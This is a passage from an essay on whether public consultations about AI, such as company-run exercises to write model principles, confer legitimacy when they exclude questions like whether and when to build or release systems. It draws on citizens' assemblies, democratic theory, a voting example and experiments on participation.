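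Both sets of rules apply once a public body has a proposal or is preparing one. They help people who want the option of saying "no" to a proposal, but seldom help people whose question no authority has taken up. *Mechanisms for Including Publics in Administrative Governance* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint about the United States, where agencies mostly invite comments after they have drafted a rule. It argues for involving the public from when an agency sets its agenda.

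### A council that chooses the questions

In February 2019, the parliament of East Belgium, the German-speaking part of the country, voted unanimously to set up a permanent citizens' council that decides what citizens' assemblies will discuss. The parliament serves fewer than 80,000 people and has powers over matters such as schools and social care.

1. The council picks a topic. It has 24 members, chosen by lot from people who have served in earlier assemblies, and they stay for eighteen months. They can choose their own topic or one that the government, a party in parliament or a group of at least 100 residents has proposed.
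2. The council calls an assembly of 25 to 50 residents, which meets over several weekends and writes recommendations.
3. Members of the assembly present the recommendations to a parliamentary committee in public. The committee and the responsible minister have to say what they will do about each one, and give reasons if they reject it.
4. Parliament and the assembly's members meet again later to check what has happened, and the council keeps track in between.

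The first three assemblies dealt with nursing care, schooling for children with special needs, and affordable housing. None of these topics threatened the parliament that had to respond, though housing and care are expensive. Like the Swiss assembly on AI, the council used its freedom to ask for improvements that a government could make.

The East Belgian council's design prevents demands from being dropped in several of the ways they were elsewhere. A minister cannot write a remit that rules a topic out. An official cannot quietly leave a recommendation out of a summary, as could happen in Canada, because the people who wrote it will be in the room when the committee answers. Parliament does not have to agree with the recommendations. It is hard to tell which measures on care or housing politicians would have taken anyway, because there is no comparable region without a council, but the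 council has certainly changed which questions get a public answer.

However, an assembly takes months, so the council must turn down other topics for each one it accepts. A resident whose proposal is rejected may feel just as excluded as one whose question falls outside a ministry's remit. But the council's members are chosen by lot and leave after eighteen months, so they will rarely have much to lose from any particular question. They would be unlikely to meet the third part of the test for a non-decision, a stake in keeping the question out.

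The council could take up AI in East Belgium's schools next year, and parliament could act on its recommendations. But parliament could do little about how fast companies in California train their models. Those companies decide that, and one of them could set up a similar council, let it choose the question and promise to respond publicly to each recommendation.

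## Are there good reasons for leaving these questions out?

Defenders of narrow consultations have six main arguments, some of them strong. But a good reason for leaving a question out may not justify keeping quiet about it. An organiser could openly leave out the question of whether to release a model by telling participants at the start: "We are asking how our next model should answer. Our board will decide in May whether to release it, and you can write to the board at this address."

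Haringey did the opposite when it presented its cut in council tax support as unavoidable. Most organisers don't mention the missing question. This is usually harmless, because nobody can list everything a consultation is not about. It does harm when the organiser knows that many affected people care about the question, since participants may assume that somebody has settled it or that nobody else is worried. Openly stating the exclusion does not change the result of the four-part test, because the organiser still keeps the demand out, but people learn who will decide and where to take their objection. Anthropic's researchers stated in their paper that they had not dealt with public input into the company's governance. Such a statement is best placed on the page where people vote, since few participants will read a research paper afterwards.

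### Ask only what you can act on

People who answer a consultation have reason to expect that their answers could make a difference, so an organiser misleads them by asking about something it cannot change. A training principle will not stop a company from building a model, however it is worded, and the staff who run the consultation often can't stop the company either.

For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees often said that nobody at their company was clearly responsible for public participation. One thought that leading such work put a person at odds with the direction of the rest of the company. Another, at a large company, remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The researchers concluded that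 the labs' piecemeal projects gave participants no power to decide anything. If a team in that position asked participants whether to release a model, it would be collecting answers that executives had never agreed to read.

The sample is small and predates Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises. But the researchers looked for people already interested in participation. These people probably knew of more such work than their colleagues did, and even they could describe little of it.

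This argument holds for a team that writes training principles, which cannot postpone a release, but not for the company that employs it, which can. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that leading AI companies could in theory slow their models' progress at any time. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes how a company could make such decisions with public input. It ranks arrangements from level 0, where the company decides alone, to level 5, where a democratic system also decides when and how to consult. At level 1, the company chooses the remit and interprets the advice as it likes. At level 2, participants write the decision itself, and the company carries it out unless it uses a veto procedure fixed in advance. The paper gives whether to release a new model as one example of a decision that might be made at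 level 2.

The limits of a training method are a good reason to keep release dates out of a constitution, but they do not explain why a company never asks about release dates anywhere else. A government has even less excuse for leaving such questions out, because it can subsidise, buy, tax or legally restrict AI, and there is little it cannot influence except what foreign companies do abroad.

### If we stop, our rivals won't

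If a panel told a company not to build its next model and the company obeyed, its rivals would carry on, and a developer that might care less about safety would release a similar system a few months later. The panel would have achieved little beyond removing a cautious company from the market. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a version of this fear, about authoritarian powers, as a reason to keep building. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China.

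This may be a good reason for a panel to answer "build it", but it doesn't justify leaving the question out, because participants can weigh the argument like any other. They can also answer a conditional question, such as whether the company should slow down if its main rivals agree to do the same. The argument is also weaker against slowing down than against stopping. Amodei himself wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

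TIME's 2023 essay *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* also doubts that AI is an ordinary arms race. It compares AI development to a crowd crossing thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that he can at least sprint more carefully than a rival. If the ice breaks, coming first is worth nothing. Whether the comparison fits AI depends on how dangerous haste is, as does the stag-hunt account of pacing. People who disagree about that danger will also disagree about whether AI is an ordinary arms race, which is a reason to discuss the question in public.

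Companies face a legal obstacle that governments don't. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller developer, raised a different objection. He told reporters that a privately arranged slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power and money.

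A legislature can bind every company on its territory without needing them to make a deal. A government still has to worry about other countries, so it can also use the argument about rivals, but only foreign ones. Leaving a question out makes neither a company nor a government safer. A company that doesn't ask mainly avoids the embarrassment of a published "no".

### Broad questions get vague answers

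The question "What do you think about AI?" is hard to answer usefully. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues about a project that asked members of the public to discuss the benefits, harms and uses of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Another practitioner said working on a product gave the conversation goals and produced "much clearer feedback". Anthropic's pilots without seed statements had a similar problem with off-topic entries. Groves and colleagues conclude that successful participation needs a clear use case, which general-purpose models lack.

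However, a basic question can be narrow. "Should this company release its next model before outside evaluators have finished testing it?" has a definite subject and only a few possible answers. It is narrower than several of the questions Canada asked about its AI strategy. The practitioner whose project had lacked focus similarly suggested that a specific technology could serve as a way into wider social questions. People in the industry also find the basic question clear enough to ask themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work on AI at all, and says that the question was not just "whether" to build it but also "how". Consultations have mostly asked only how to build it.

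Some methods would handle the first half badly. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, tested one with a grant from OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme. In a collective dialogue, people read about an issue, write answers to open questions and vote on one another's answers. Software estimates how each participant would have voted on the answers they didn't see, and picks out those with support across age groups, religions, parties and other groups. A language model turns these answers into draft rules. Experts and a second group of the public revise the rules, and about 1,000 people vote on the result.

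The designers acknowledge that this approach works by finding consensus and has no direct way to deal with an issue on which people disagree but somebody must decide. Whether to build more powerful AI may well be such an issue. They suggest that an organiser could count approval votes instead, which would at least show how people are divided. The question would still need careful wording, because support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered.

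These are reasons to spend more effort on the question. If an organiser cannot word the question in time, it can say so and publish whatever participants write about the subject unprompted. Governments can handle messy answers better than a small research team can, and Britain did so with the replies to its copyright consultation.

### Some questions take longer to learn about

An uninformed vote can be worse than no vote, because somebody may act on it. Judging whether a new model could help a criminal make a biological weapon requires specialists with access to the model, and even they may disagree. One practitioner at a start-up asked Groves and colleagues what it means to engage people who are affected by the latest systems but know little about them. Two other practitioners said that companies often bring in subject experts instead of ordinary people.

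Konya and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that their method works only for issues on which the public can learn enough in a short time, and that it may not work well for long, technical policies. They tried it on how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 Americans and cost roughly $10,000 in recruitment. Between 75% and 81% supported the final guidelines. Vaccines are a difficult subject, but judging the guidelines required less knowledge than that suggests. Under one of them, the assistant should trust medical journals over drug companies when the two contradict each other. A person can judge that rule without knowing whether any particular vaccine works, so the results don't show that two weeks would be enough for a question about the pace of AI.

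The designers' remedy is a longer process, more like the Swiss assembly on AI, in which participants can question experts. Participants still wouldn't be engineers, but they may not need to be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators estimate a six-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and doctors estimate it would also hold up a treatment that could save 20,000 lives. Experts have to supply these estimates, and they may get them wrong. But once everyone accepts the numbers, more expertise in machine learning won't settle whether the delay is worth it. An essay published by Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, likewise argues that good collective decisions about AI need people's values as well as technical expertise.

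Who teaches the participants also matters. Konya and colleagues warn that their facilitators make many influential decisions and can damage the process if they are biased or ignorant. A company that taught participants about its own release plans would have an interest in the outcome. But it also knows things about its unreleased models that nobody else does, so it is up to the company to correct part of the public's ignorance. A government could legislate to make it disclose more, and could pay somebody independent to explain what it discloses.

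Of the six arguments, this is the best one for keeping a question out of a half-hour survey. An organiser should still tell participants that the question exists, that it needs a longer process, and who, if anyone, will run that process.

### Leave it to legislatures

A panel of a thousand people that a company recruits through a survey firm has no mandate to decide what a whole country may build, and voters can't remove it as they can a legislature. If a private company let its own panel settle whether anyone may develop superintelligence, it would be taking over a public decision, even if the panel looked democratic.

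Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes a general case against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimation, duplicates existing governance, takes so many resources that it leads to injustice, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices behind the calls for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive bodies that already take part in collective decisions more democratic.

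*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out the first of these objections, which is that participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. It could be justified where something has coercive power, has pervasive effects on people's lives, or draws people into a system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI meets none of these conditions, because it coerces people only where an institution such as a court already does, its pervasive effects come from the underlying structure of society, and it neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.

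Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people cannot opt out of AI once hospitals, banks and courts depend on it, which they call coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word a good deal, since it would mean people are also coerced into using electricity. Their answer on pervasive effects is better. A developer who decides what counts as a "fair" result affects particular groups of people, so at least some of the effects come from the design. Ovadya and colleagues avoid the argument over coercion. They see a stronger case for sharing a decision when it has large effects on outsiders who cannot reasonably escape them, and they give safety thresholds for releasing more capable models as a plausible example. Himmelreich's paper also dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT, when it was easier to think of AI as a set of tools inside existing institutions.

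Two other replies are more general. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that people who want outside democratic control of AI underestimate how far AI already influences democratic processes. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight plausible but mistaken arguments against democratising AI, while accepting that it may have real drawbacks. Neither reply shows that a company's panel is the right place to decide whether to build AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés prefer representative groups to involving everyone, but they hold that the people affected by a system would have real control only if they could refuse its development.

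Himmelreich's objection that participation duplicates existing governance matters most here, because it depends on what existing institutions do. A company's panel duplicates a legislature's work only if the legislature is doing that work. Otherwise, telling participants that the question belongs to the legislature leaves the company to decide it alone. A forum can take up a question only if it has the power to decide it and is likely to do so before the company's choice becomes hard to reverse.

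British copyright comes close to meeting this condition. The issue was already before Parliament, so a company could fairly have referred British novelists to Parliament. The pace of AI is different, because the companies' own decisions stand while politicians argue. Politicians in Washington and London argued about the pace in 2026, and Ramos's *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* describes growing pressure for regulation in Congress. A general law might also leave each company to choose its release dates within the rules, and a legislature is unlikely to debate whether one firm should wait another three months.

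Company leaders do not act as if they could leave the matter to legislatures either. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. By September, Amodei wanted companies to set standards together while legislation went ahead, because passing laws takes time. That may be sensible, but a company that acts because legislatures are slow cannot reassure its panel that a legislature is dealing with the question. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow. Ramos says that firms which profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk societies accept.

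Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but consider it insufficient, since companies know more, move faster and operate across borders. But a company could cite a well-run panel of the kind they propose as proof that it needs no regulation. Ramos similarly worries that Amodei's proposals could be an attempt to pre-empt the government. An organiser could reduce this risk by sending the panel's conclusions to legislators as evidence, without claiming that they settle the matter.

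If a legislature has taken up the excluded question, a company can run a narrow panel and tell people where that question is being debated. If none has, an honest company would have to admit that it will decide the question itself. A government has a much weaker case for saying that a question belongs to the legislature, because ministers can usually put the question before it. Canadian ministers, for example, could have asked people whether to promote AI adoption and then taken the answers to Parliament.

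### Start small

An organisation that has never consulted anyone will probably do it badly at first. The practitioners in Groves and colleagues' study said that participation was expensive and that their colleagues lacked the skills for it. One wanted more participation but expected work on making language models truthful to come first. In such a company, a modest success may persuade managers to pay for a second attempt, and a chaotic argument about whether the company should exist could end the programme. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that taking on too much at once can backfire.

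Some evidence suggests that small exercises lead to more. OpenAI's grants led to a permanent team and then to its study of the Model Spec. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause from its 2023 public constitution to train a model it released. That is a small part of the constitution's 75 principles, but it extended the public's influence beyond the research model.

But progress can mean more power over the same subject or a wider range of subjects, and only the second would bring in the excluded questions. A company could move from level 1 to level 3, where it must follow the participants' decision, and still let them decide only a chatbot's tone. Ovadya and colleagues allow for this by letting one organisation be at different levels for different decisions. From 2023 to 2025, the company exercises covered more products and more countries, but their remits remained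 limited to behaviour and use.

Others also learn little from small exercises if nobody publishes what went wrong. Interviewees told Groves and colleagues that companies had no incentive to report on participation and might treat their methods as a trade secret. Anthropic published an unusually full account of its 2023 exercise, which makes that exercise more useful as a first step than a private pilot that worked better.

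Starting small is a fair reason for a narrow first consultation. The reason becomes less convincing with each later consultation, unless the organiser says what must happen before the agenda widens. A company could promise that if two panels on behaviour meet published standards, the third will consider the conditions for releasing its next model. Governments can hardly claim inexperience, since Britain put a basic question to the public in its GM debate more than twenty years ago.

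## Can a consultation limited to model behaviour confer legitimacy?

Suppose an organiser has a good reason for a narrow remit and says openly what it has left out. It recruits a fair cross-section of the public, lets them choose the rules for a chatbot, and trains the chatbot on those rules. The consultation still excludes the questions of whether to build the chatbot, when to release it and whose data to use. Whether it can confer any legitimacy depends on how much control over the agenda people need before they have reason to accept the result.

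### The argument that it cannot

The best-known statement of this requirement comes from Robert Dahl. Bachrach and Baratz had criticised his study of New Haven when they described the second face of power. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl gave five criteria for a democratic process, which O'Flynn and Sood use in *What Would Dahl Say?* to judge citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. All adults who are subject to a group's decisions should belong to the group. They should have an adequate and equal chance to say what they want, to learn which choice would serve them best, and to cast an equal vote at the decisive stage. Finally, they should control the agenda, which Dahl defined as having the "exclusive opportunity to decide how matters are to be placed on the agenda".

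Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, considers Dahl's criterion the clearest statement by any political theorist that democracy and agenda-setting belong together. The criterion is less demanding than it sounds, because Dahl allowed a people to delegate matters to judges or administrators as long as it could take them back.

In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989) argues that an outcome is democratically legitimate if and only if free and equal people could have agreed on it by giving one another reasons. In his ideal procedure, anyone capable of such reasoning can put an issue on the agenda, propose a solution or criticise someone else's. Participants may even question the existing system of rights, except where free discussion depends on it. A consultation on AI that followed this procedure would therefore let participants discuss the company's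 right to build and own the model.

The case against narrow consultations can be put in six steps.

1. A decision has democratic legitimacy only if the people subject to it controlled the agenda it came from.
2. When a company consults on model behaviour, the company controls the agenda, and it leaves out whether to build the system, when to release it and whose data to use.
3. The people affected have no other forum where they can settle those matters.
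4. So the consultation gives no democratic legitimacy to the building of the system, its release or its use of data.
5. A rule about the system's behaviour has an effect only because somebody built and released the system.
6. So the rule has no democratic legitimacy either.

The second step accurately describes the company exercises. The third is true of only some questions. British novelists could take their objections to Parliament, but people who wanted slower AI development had no comparable forum.

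The first step needs more defence because Dahl was writing about groups that make binding decisions for their members, and a chatbot company does not govern its users in that sense. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) responds with the example of social media, where private companies decide what billions of people may say and the public experiences this as something close to public power. This makes Dahl's criteria relevant to a company whose products affect people on a similar scale, even though the company is not a state.

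"Only if" is also too strict. Dahl and Cohen both described ideals, which real institutions meet to some degree, and if every shortfall removed all legitimacy, hardly any institution would be legitimate. O'Flynn and Sood find that Deliberative Polls, the format of Meta's forums, do poorly on control of the agenda. Danish consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts about a technology, do better because participants help to set the agenda and choose the experts, though they do not choose which technology to discuss. O'Flynn and Sood partly blame funding, since sponsors pay for these events to get an answer to a particular question.

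### One hundred people and a missing option

A small example shows what goes wrong when an organiser leaves out an option. Suppose a hundred people will be affected by a choice between AI system A, AI system B and no system (N), and they rank these options as follows.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | N | A | B |
| 25 | N | B | A |
| 20 | A | B | N |
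| 15 | B | A | N |

The organiser offers only A and B. The 40 people in the first row and the 20 in the third vote for A, so A wins 60 to 40. If the organiser had let them choose between A and no system, the first two rows would have voted for no system, and A would have lost 65 to 35. B would have lost to no system by the same margin.

The vote shows that most people prefer A to B. This is useful if the company is going to build one of them anyway, because choosing B would leave 60 people with a system they like less. But the vote does not show that most people want A, since two-thirds of A's voters would rather have had no system.

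Studying the result more closely would not reveal this. If everybody in another town wanted a system, and 60 people ranked A first while 40 ranked B first, the vote there would also be 60 to 40, even though the two towns differ sharply on whether to have a system at all. If the objectors in the original group stayed at home, the remaining 35 people would split 20 to 15, giving A 57% of the vote instead of 60%. Only the low turnout would suggest a problem.

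Something similar happened in a consultation with far more power than any company has offered. The Canadian province of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly whether to change its voting system, and promised a referendum on any alternative the assembly recommended. But the assembly could not change the legislature's size of 79 seats. O'Flynn and Sood explain that this ruled out systems that need more seats, including one that might have given most members the strong local representation they seemed to want. The assembly therefore recommended the system it preferred among those that could work with 79 seats.

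Adding the missing option does not guarantee a final answer. Suppose the organiser in the example also offers the option of introducing A after a year of independent testing, and 30 of the 65 objectors prefer this to no system. If the 35 people who want a system also prefer a tested A to nothing, tested A beats no system by 65 to 35. Similarly, support for a ban on advanced AI falls sharply in polls that include safety standards as an option.

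People can also manipulate an agenda by adding to it. Carpenter recalls how the American senator Chauncey Depew slowed a popular proposal to let voters elect senators directly. He bundled it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which southern senators would not accept. Many people would have wanted a simple vote on the original proposal. So it matters who can add options and why, as well as how many options there are.

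### Does a closed agenda confer nothing?

If all six steps are accepted, a narrow consultation gives a company no additional legitimacy. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this view. It argues that however thoughtful Anthropic's constitution may be, hard intellectual work does not give a company democratic authority, which must come from public institutions. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, write in *Power to the People?* (2022) that participation convened by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

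A company cannot acquire public authority by running a consultation. But if a closed agenda meant that a consultation could confer no legitimacy at all, many respectable institutions would lack legitimacy too. A jury cannot decide whether theft should be a crime, and a town council cannot decide whether the country should have an army, yet people still have reason to accept the decisions they do make.

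A legislature sets the limits on juries and councils, and voters can replace the legislature, so they still have a say over the questions those bodies exclude. O'Flynn and Sood similarly write of citizens' assemblies that one would not expect every institution to meet every criterion, and that what matters in the end is the democratic system as a whole. If Parliament had debated AI tutors in schools and voted to allow them, a ministry could consult parents only on how the tutors should behave, and the narrow remit would do little harm. A company that sets the limits of its own consultation does so without such a vote.

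That makes the company's position weaker than the ministry's, but the participants' choice still has some value. In the example, the 65 people who want no system still have views about A and B. If the company would otherwise have chosen for them, a fair vote gives them a reason to accept A over B, even as they continue to oppose the system.

### A rule that is legitimate if the system exists

A narrow consultation more plausibly confers legitimacy only on the narrow rule it covers. If a landlord turns half of a shared garden into a car park without asking anyone, then lets the tenants vote on where the spaces go, the tenants have had a fair say about the layout. The vote gives a tenant who wanted to keep the garden a reason to park between the agreed lines, but no reason to think the landlord was entitled to build the car park.

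On this view, the sixth step does not follow from the fifth. The rule has an effect only if the system exists, but people can have good reason to accept a rule for a situation they never agreed to. Workers who opposed a merger, for example, still have good reason to elect representatives to the new company's safety committee.

Even this limited legitimacy has conditions. The participants must be a fair sample of the people who will live with the rule, or at least a sample whose limits the organiser states. They must be able to add and reject rules within the narrow subject, and their choice must decide the outcome. Dahl's criterion of an equal vote applies "at the decisive stage", but in the company exercises the company's own staff made the final decisions. The public's choice supports only the wording people chose, and that support weakens as the company edits it further.

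Another condition, which is easier to overlook, is that the answer to the narrow question must not depend on the answer to the excluded one. Suppose 100 people decide whether a chatbot should answer medical questions in full or always refer users to a doctor. If the company releases the chatbot next week, 70 want referrals, but if it waits for a year of clinical trials, 55 want full answers. If the consultation does not mention the release date, its result will depend on what participants assume about the date. The company could fix this fairly easily, without letting participants choose the date, by stating it or by asking the question once for each possible date.

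In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) describe many of these earlier choices and where the public could take part in them. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences into a joint decision. The first choice is whether to develop and use an AI system in a given setting at all. The later ones concern data collection, labelling, model design and training goals. Bachmann and colleagues argue that meaningful collective control requires attention to all of these choices. Their framework is theoretical, and they have not tested it with the public, but it shows that a vote on a chatbot's behaviour takes for granted a series of decisions that others have made.

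It is reasonable to ask people for rules "if we release this" while the release is still in doubt. But when a company consults on one product after another and always assumes the release, the condition becomes empty, because participants can no longer expect the company to withhold a product.

### Are fair principles or good results enough?

Some defenders of narrow consultation would say that control of the agenda is the wrong standard. They would argue that people will always disagree about morality, so the most anyone can ask is that the rules for AI be fair to everyone or work well.

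In his influential paper *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that the task of AI alignment is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. He considered three ways to do this. The first is to look for values that different traditions already share, perhaps in the idea of human rights. The second is to use the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. The third is to combine people's actual views through voting or some other form of social choice.

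This is a good answer to the question of which values an AI system should follow. It explains why a company should not train its own staff's morality into a product for a billion people. But none of these methods requires a narrow agenda. Someone behind the veil does not know whether she will be a shareholder in an AI company, a translator who loses her job or a patient cured by an AI-designed drug. She would want to know how the chatbot talks, but surely also how fast the technology will arrive and who will be worse off because of it. If fairness is the standard, excluding those questions also needs a fair justification.

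The veil of ignorance is also a thought experiment that a single philosopher can carry out alone. If it succeeds, it gives people reason to think the principles are fair, but it gives nobody the authority to impose them. Gabriel does not seem to think that participation organised by a company can supply that authority. *Power to the People?*, which he co-wrote, warns that such participation is no substitute for democratic politics.

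A simpler argument is that if the rules make the chatbot honest and safe, most users will not care who wrote them, just as few passengers care who wrote the standards for aircraft engines. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) contrasts letting experts decide a system's moral constraints with letting the people affected decide them. Experts could well do better on some subjects. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, points out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, and that the legitimacy of a process for making norms is distinct from the quality of the norms.

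That distinction also counts against the appeal to results. If a legitimate process can produce a bad rule, a process with no legitimacy can produce a good one. Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, describes an ideal of self-rule that requires laws to be both good for the people and decided by them. Suppose two companies train their chatbots on identical constitutions. One company wrote its text alone, and the other must follow a public assembly that can amend the text every year. The chatbots behave alike today. But if users of the first chatbot come to dislike a rule, they can only complain or leave, while users of the second can get the assembly to change it.

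Passengers can trust engine standards without reading them partly because a public regulator enforces them and a legislature can change that regulator's powers. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* draws a similar lesson from social media, where useful services still met a political backlash because people did not accept the companies' authority. Good results give people a reason to use a product, and often to leave its rules alone, but they do not settle who had the right to make those rules. Nor is a chatbot's good behaviour evidence that the company released it at the right time.

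*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a better argument for written constitutions. When a developer trains a model on the scattered judgements of paid raters, outsiders can hardly tell which values went into it. A written list of principles lets them read those values and argue about them. This makes public control easier later, even if the first list came from a narrow consultation or none. The article also notes that the model given the public's constitution performed well, which removes one excuse for not consulting the public.

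### The power to object afterwards

If people cannot set the agenda in advance, they might instead be able to challenge the result. The political theorist Philip Pettit developed this idea, called contestability, for governments. He held that citizens should be able to go to a court or an ombudsman when a decision ignores their interests. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply the idea to AI companies. They see a restricted agenda as one way company-run participation excludes people, because companies may leave out contentious subjects, intentionally or not. They give three requirements for public challenges to work.

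People must be able to organise. The groups that boycotted Canada's AI consultation could do so because they already had members, staff and contact with one another. Most chatbot users have no way to find each other.

Power must also be divided, so that the company does not judge complaints about itself. People also need information from independent sources. Someone who thinks a company released a model too early cannot argue this well if only the company has seen the test results.

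Rahman's *Participation and Power* describes an arrangement of this kind in Oakland, California. In 2013 a coalition of community groups helped negotiate an agreement on the redevelopment of an army base, with promises about working conditions and local investment. A board with members from unions, local groups and the developers could then hear complaints from workers and residents when the project fell short of these promises. The board gave people real influence over how the developers carried out their plans, but it let the project go ahead and wasn't a way to contest whether the base should be redeveloped.

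A complaints system for AI could have the same limit. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that research on public input deals almost entirely with the period before release, such as how the public could shape a Model Spec. It argues that democratic legitimacy also depends on people being able to give their views on what is already happening, and "to revoke consent". It therefore proposes that the public report problems with a system after its release, so that patterns emerge from many separate reports. This would give the public some power over release if enough reports about dangerous medical advice could force a company to withdraw a model, but public input would still be limited to model behaviour if the reports could only lead to a new rule about medical advice.

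Contestability can therefore supply some of the legitimacy that a closed consultation lacks, provided that people can challenge how the company handled the excluded question and somebody independent can uphold the challenge. It suits decisions that a company can reverse. A company can rewrite a rule about tone within weeks, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or give workers back the year they wanted to prepare for that model. People need a say in irreversible decisions before the company acts.

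Challenges can also take a long time. Carpenter describes how opponents of slavery in Britain and the United States petitioned legislatures when much of the debate rested on the assumption that politicians could not or should not address the subject. The petitioners eventually put abolition on the agenda, and Carpenter thinks such campaigns should be judged partly by whether they change what politics is about. But enslaved people lived under the old agenda for decades while the petitioning continued.

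### When approval of the rules passes for approval of the product

Even if a consultation confers legitimacy only on a rule, other people may take it to mean more, and this can happen without anyone lying. For example, a company might announce that the public helped to write its chatbot's principles. A newspaper might shorten this to "public helped design chatbot", and a legislator who reads the headline might conclude that people are happy with the product.

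In *Position*, a paper that argues for a public "Right to AI", Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) describe a related practice called participation-washing, in which organisers invite people in without giving them real power or following through. Birhane and colleagues extend the term to organisers who use participants' voices to reach aims they had already fixed. Both papers draw on Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on city planning, whose 1969 ladder of participation has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among the forms she regarded as tokenism. Arnstein warned that participation without a redistribution of power lets the powerful claim "that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit.

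Birhane and colleagues give an older example from the British Empire, which in the 1920s governed parts of Africa through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from their involvement. The example shows that taking part in how a system works can help to justify it, even if the participants did not choose it. A chatbot survey is less coercive, since nobody has to join it and it leads to no punishments.

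By these definitions, a narrow consultation is not automatically participation-washing. If participants choose a rule and the company follows it, they have had real power over that rule. Such a consultation becomes participation-washing only when the company presents their choice as something larger. Anthropic's researchers warned against this in 2023, when they said that others might misuse their method to claim a public mandate.

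Cases of such inflation are harder to find than warnings about it, but there are some. The Canadian minister, in the AI strategy's foreword, and the Stanford lab, in describing its forum on AI agents, both claimed a larger role for the public than the questions had allowed. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, though critical, also overstates the result when it says that Anthropic's researchers "showed that democratic input works". They showed that it can produce a usable text with different priorities, but not that the text has democratic authority, which the article itself insists on elsewhere. These examples show that organisers and commentators made broad claims, but not how many readers believed them.

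Participation is harder to misuse in this way when people can say no. In 2018 a project among the Māori of New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. Companies could have used the recordings too, but Birhane and colleagues report that the community refused to share them and set its own rules for the data. Under these rules, any technology built on the recordings must directly benefit Māori people. Because the community refused, no company could present its enthusiastic participation as consent to a commercial product. Participants in the chatbot exercises had no comparable decision to make.

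### What experiments have measured

Experiments could test whether approving of a rule leads people to see the whole enterprise as legitimate. Existing experiments on perceived legitimacy have mostly studied other questions.

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere studied citizens' panels in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), an online survey experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. They compared reactions to decisions politicians made alone with reactions to decisions on which a citizens' panel had advised. Compared with decisions made without a panel, support for the political process tended to be higher when the government fully adopted the panel's recommendations, but was lower when it did not adopt them. Organisers who consult people and then ignore their advice may therefore end up with less support than if they had not consulted anyone.

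This experiment varied how the government responded to the answer but did not vary who chose the question. Its results may even give organisers a reason to keep remits narrow, since a company can more easily adopt a recommendation about tone than one about delaying a product. If observers reward adoption and do not notice which questions were excluded, a trivial consultation that the company follows completely could earn more approval than a serious one that it follows in part. The experiment did not test this possibility, but its results make it a reasonable concern.

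For *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose local development projects either at meetings of representatives or by direct vote. The direct votes made villagers much more satisfied and led them to see greater benefits in the projects. The projects changed much less than people's opinions of them, so voting can raise satisfaction even when it hardly alters the result.

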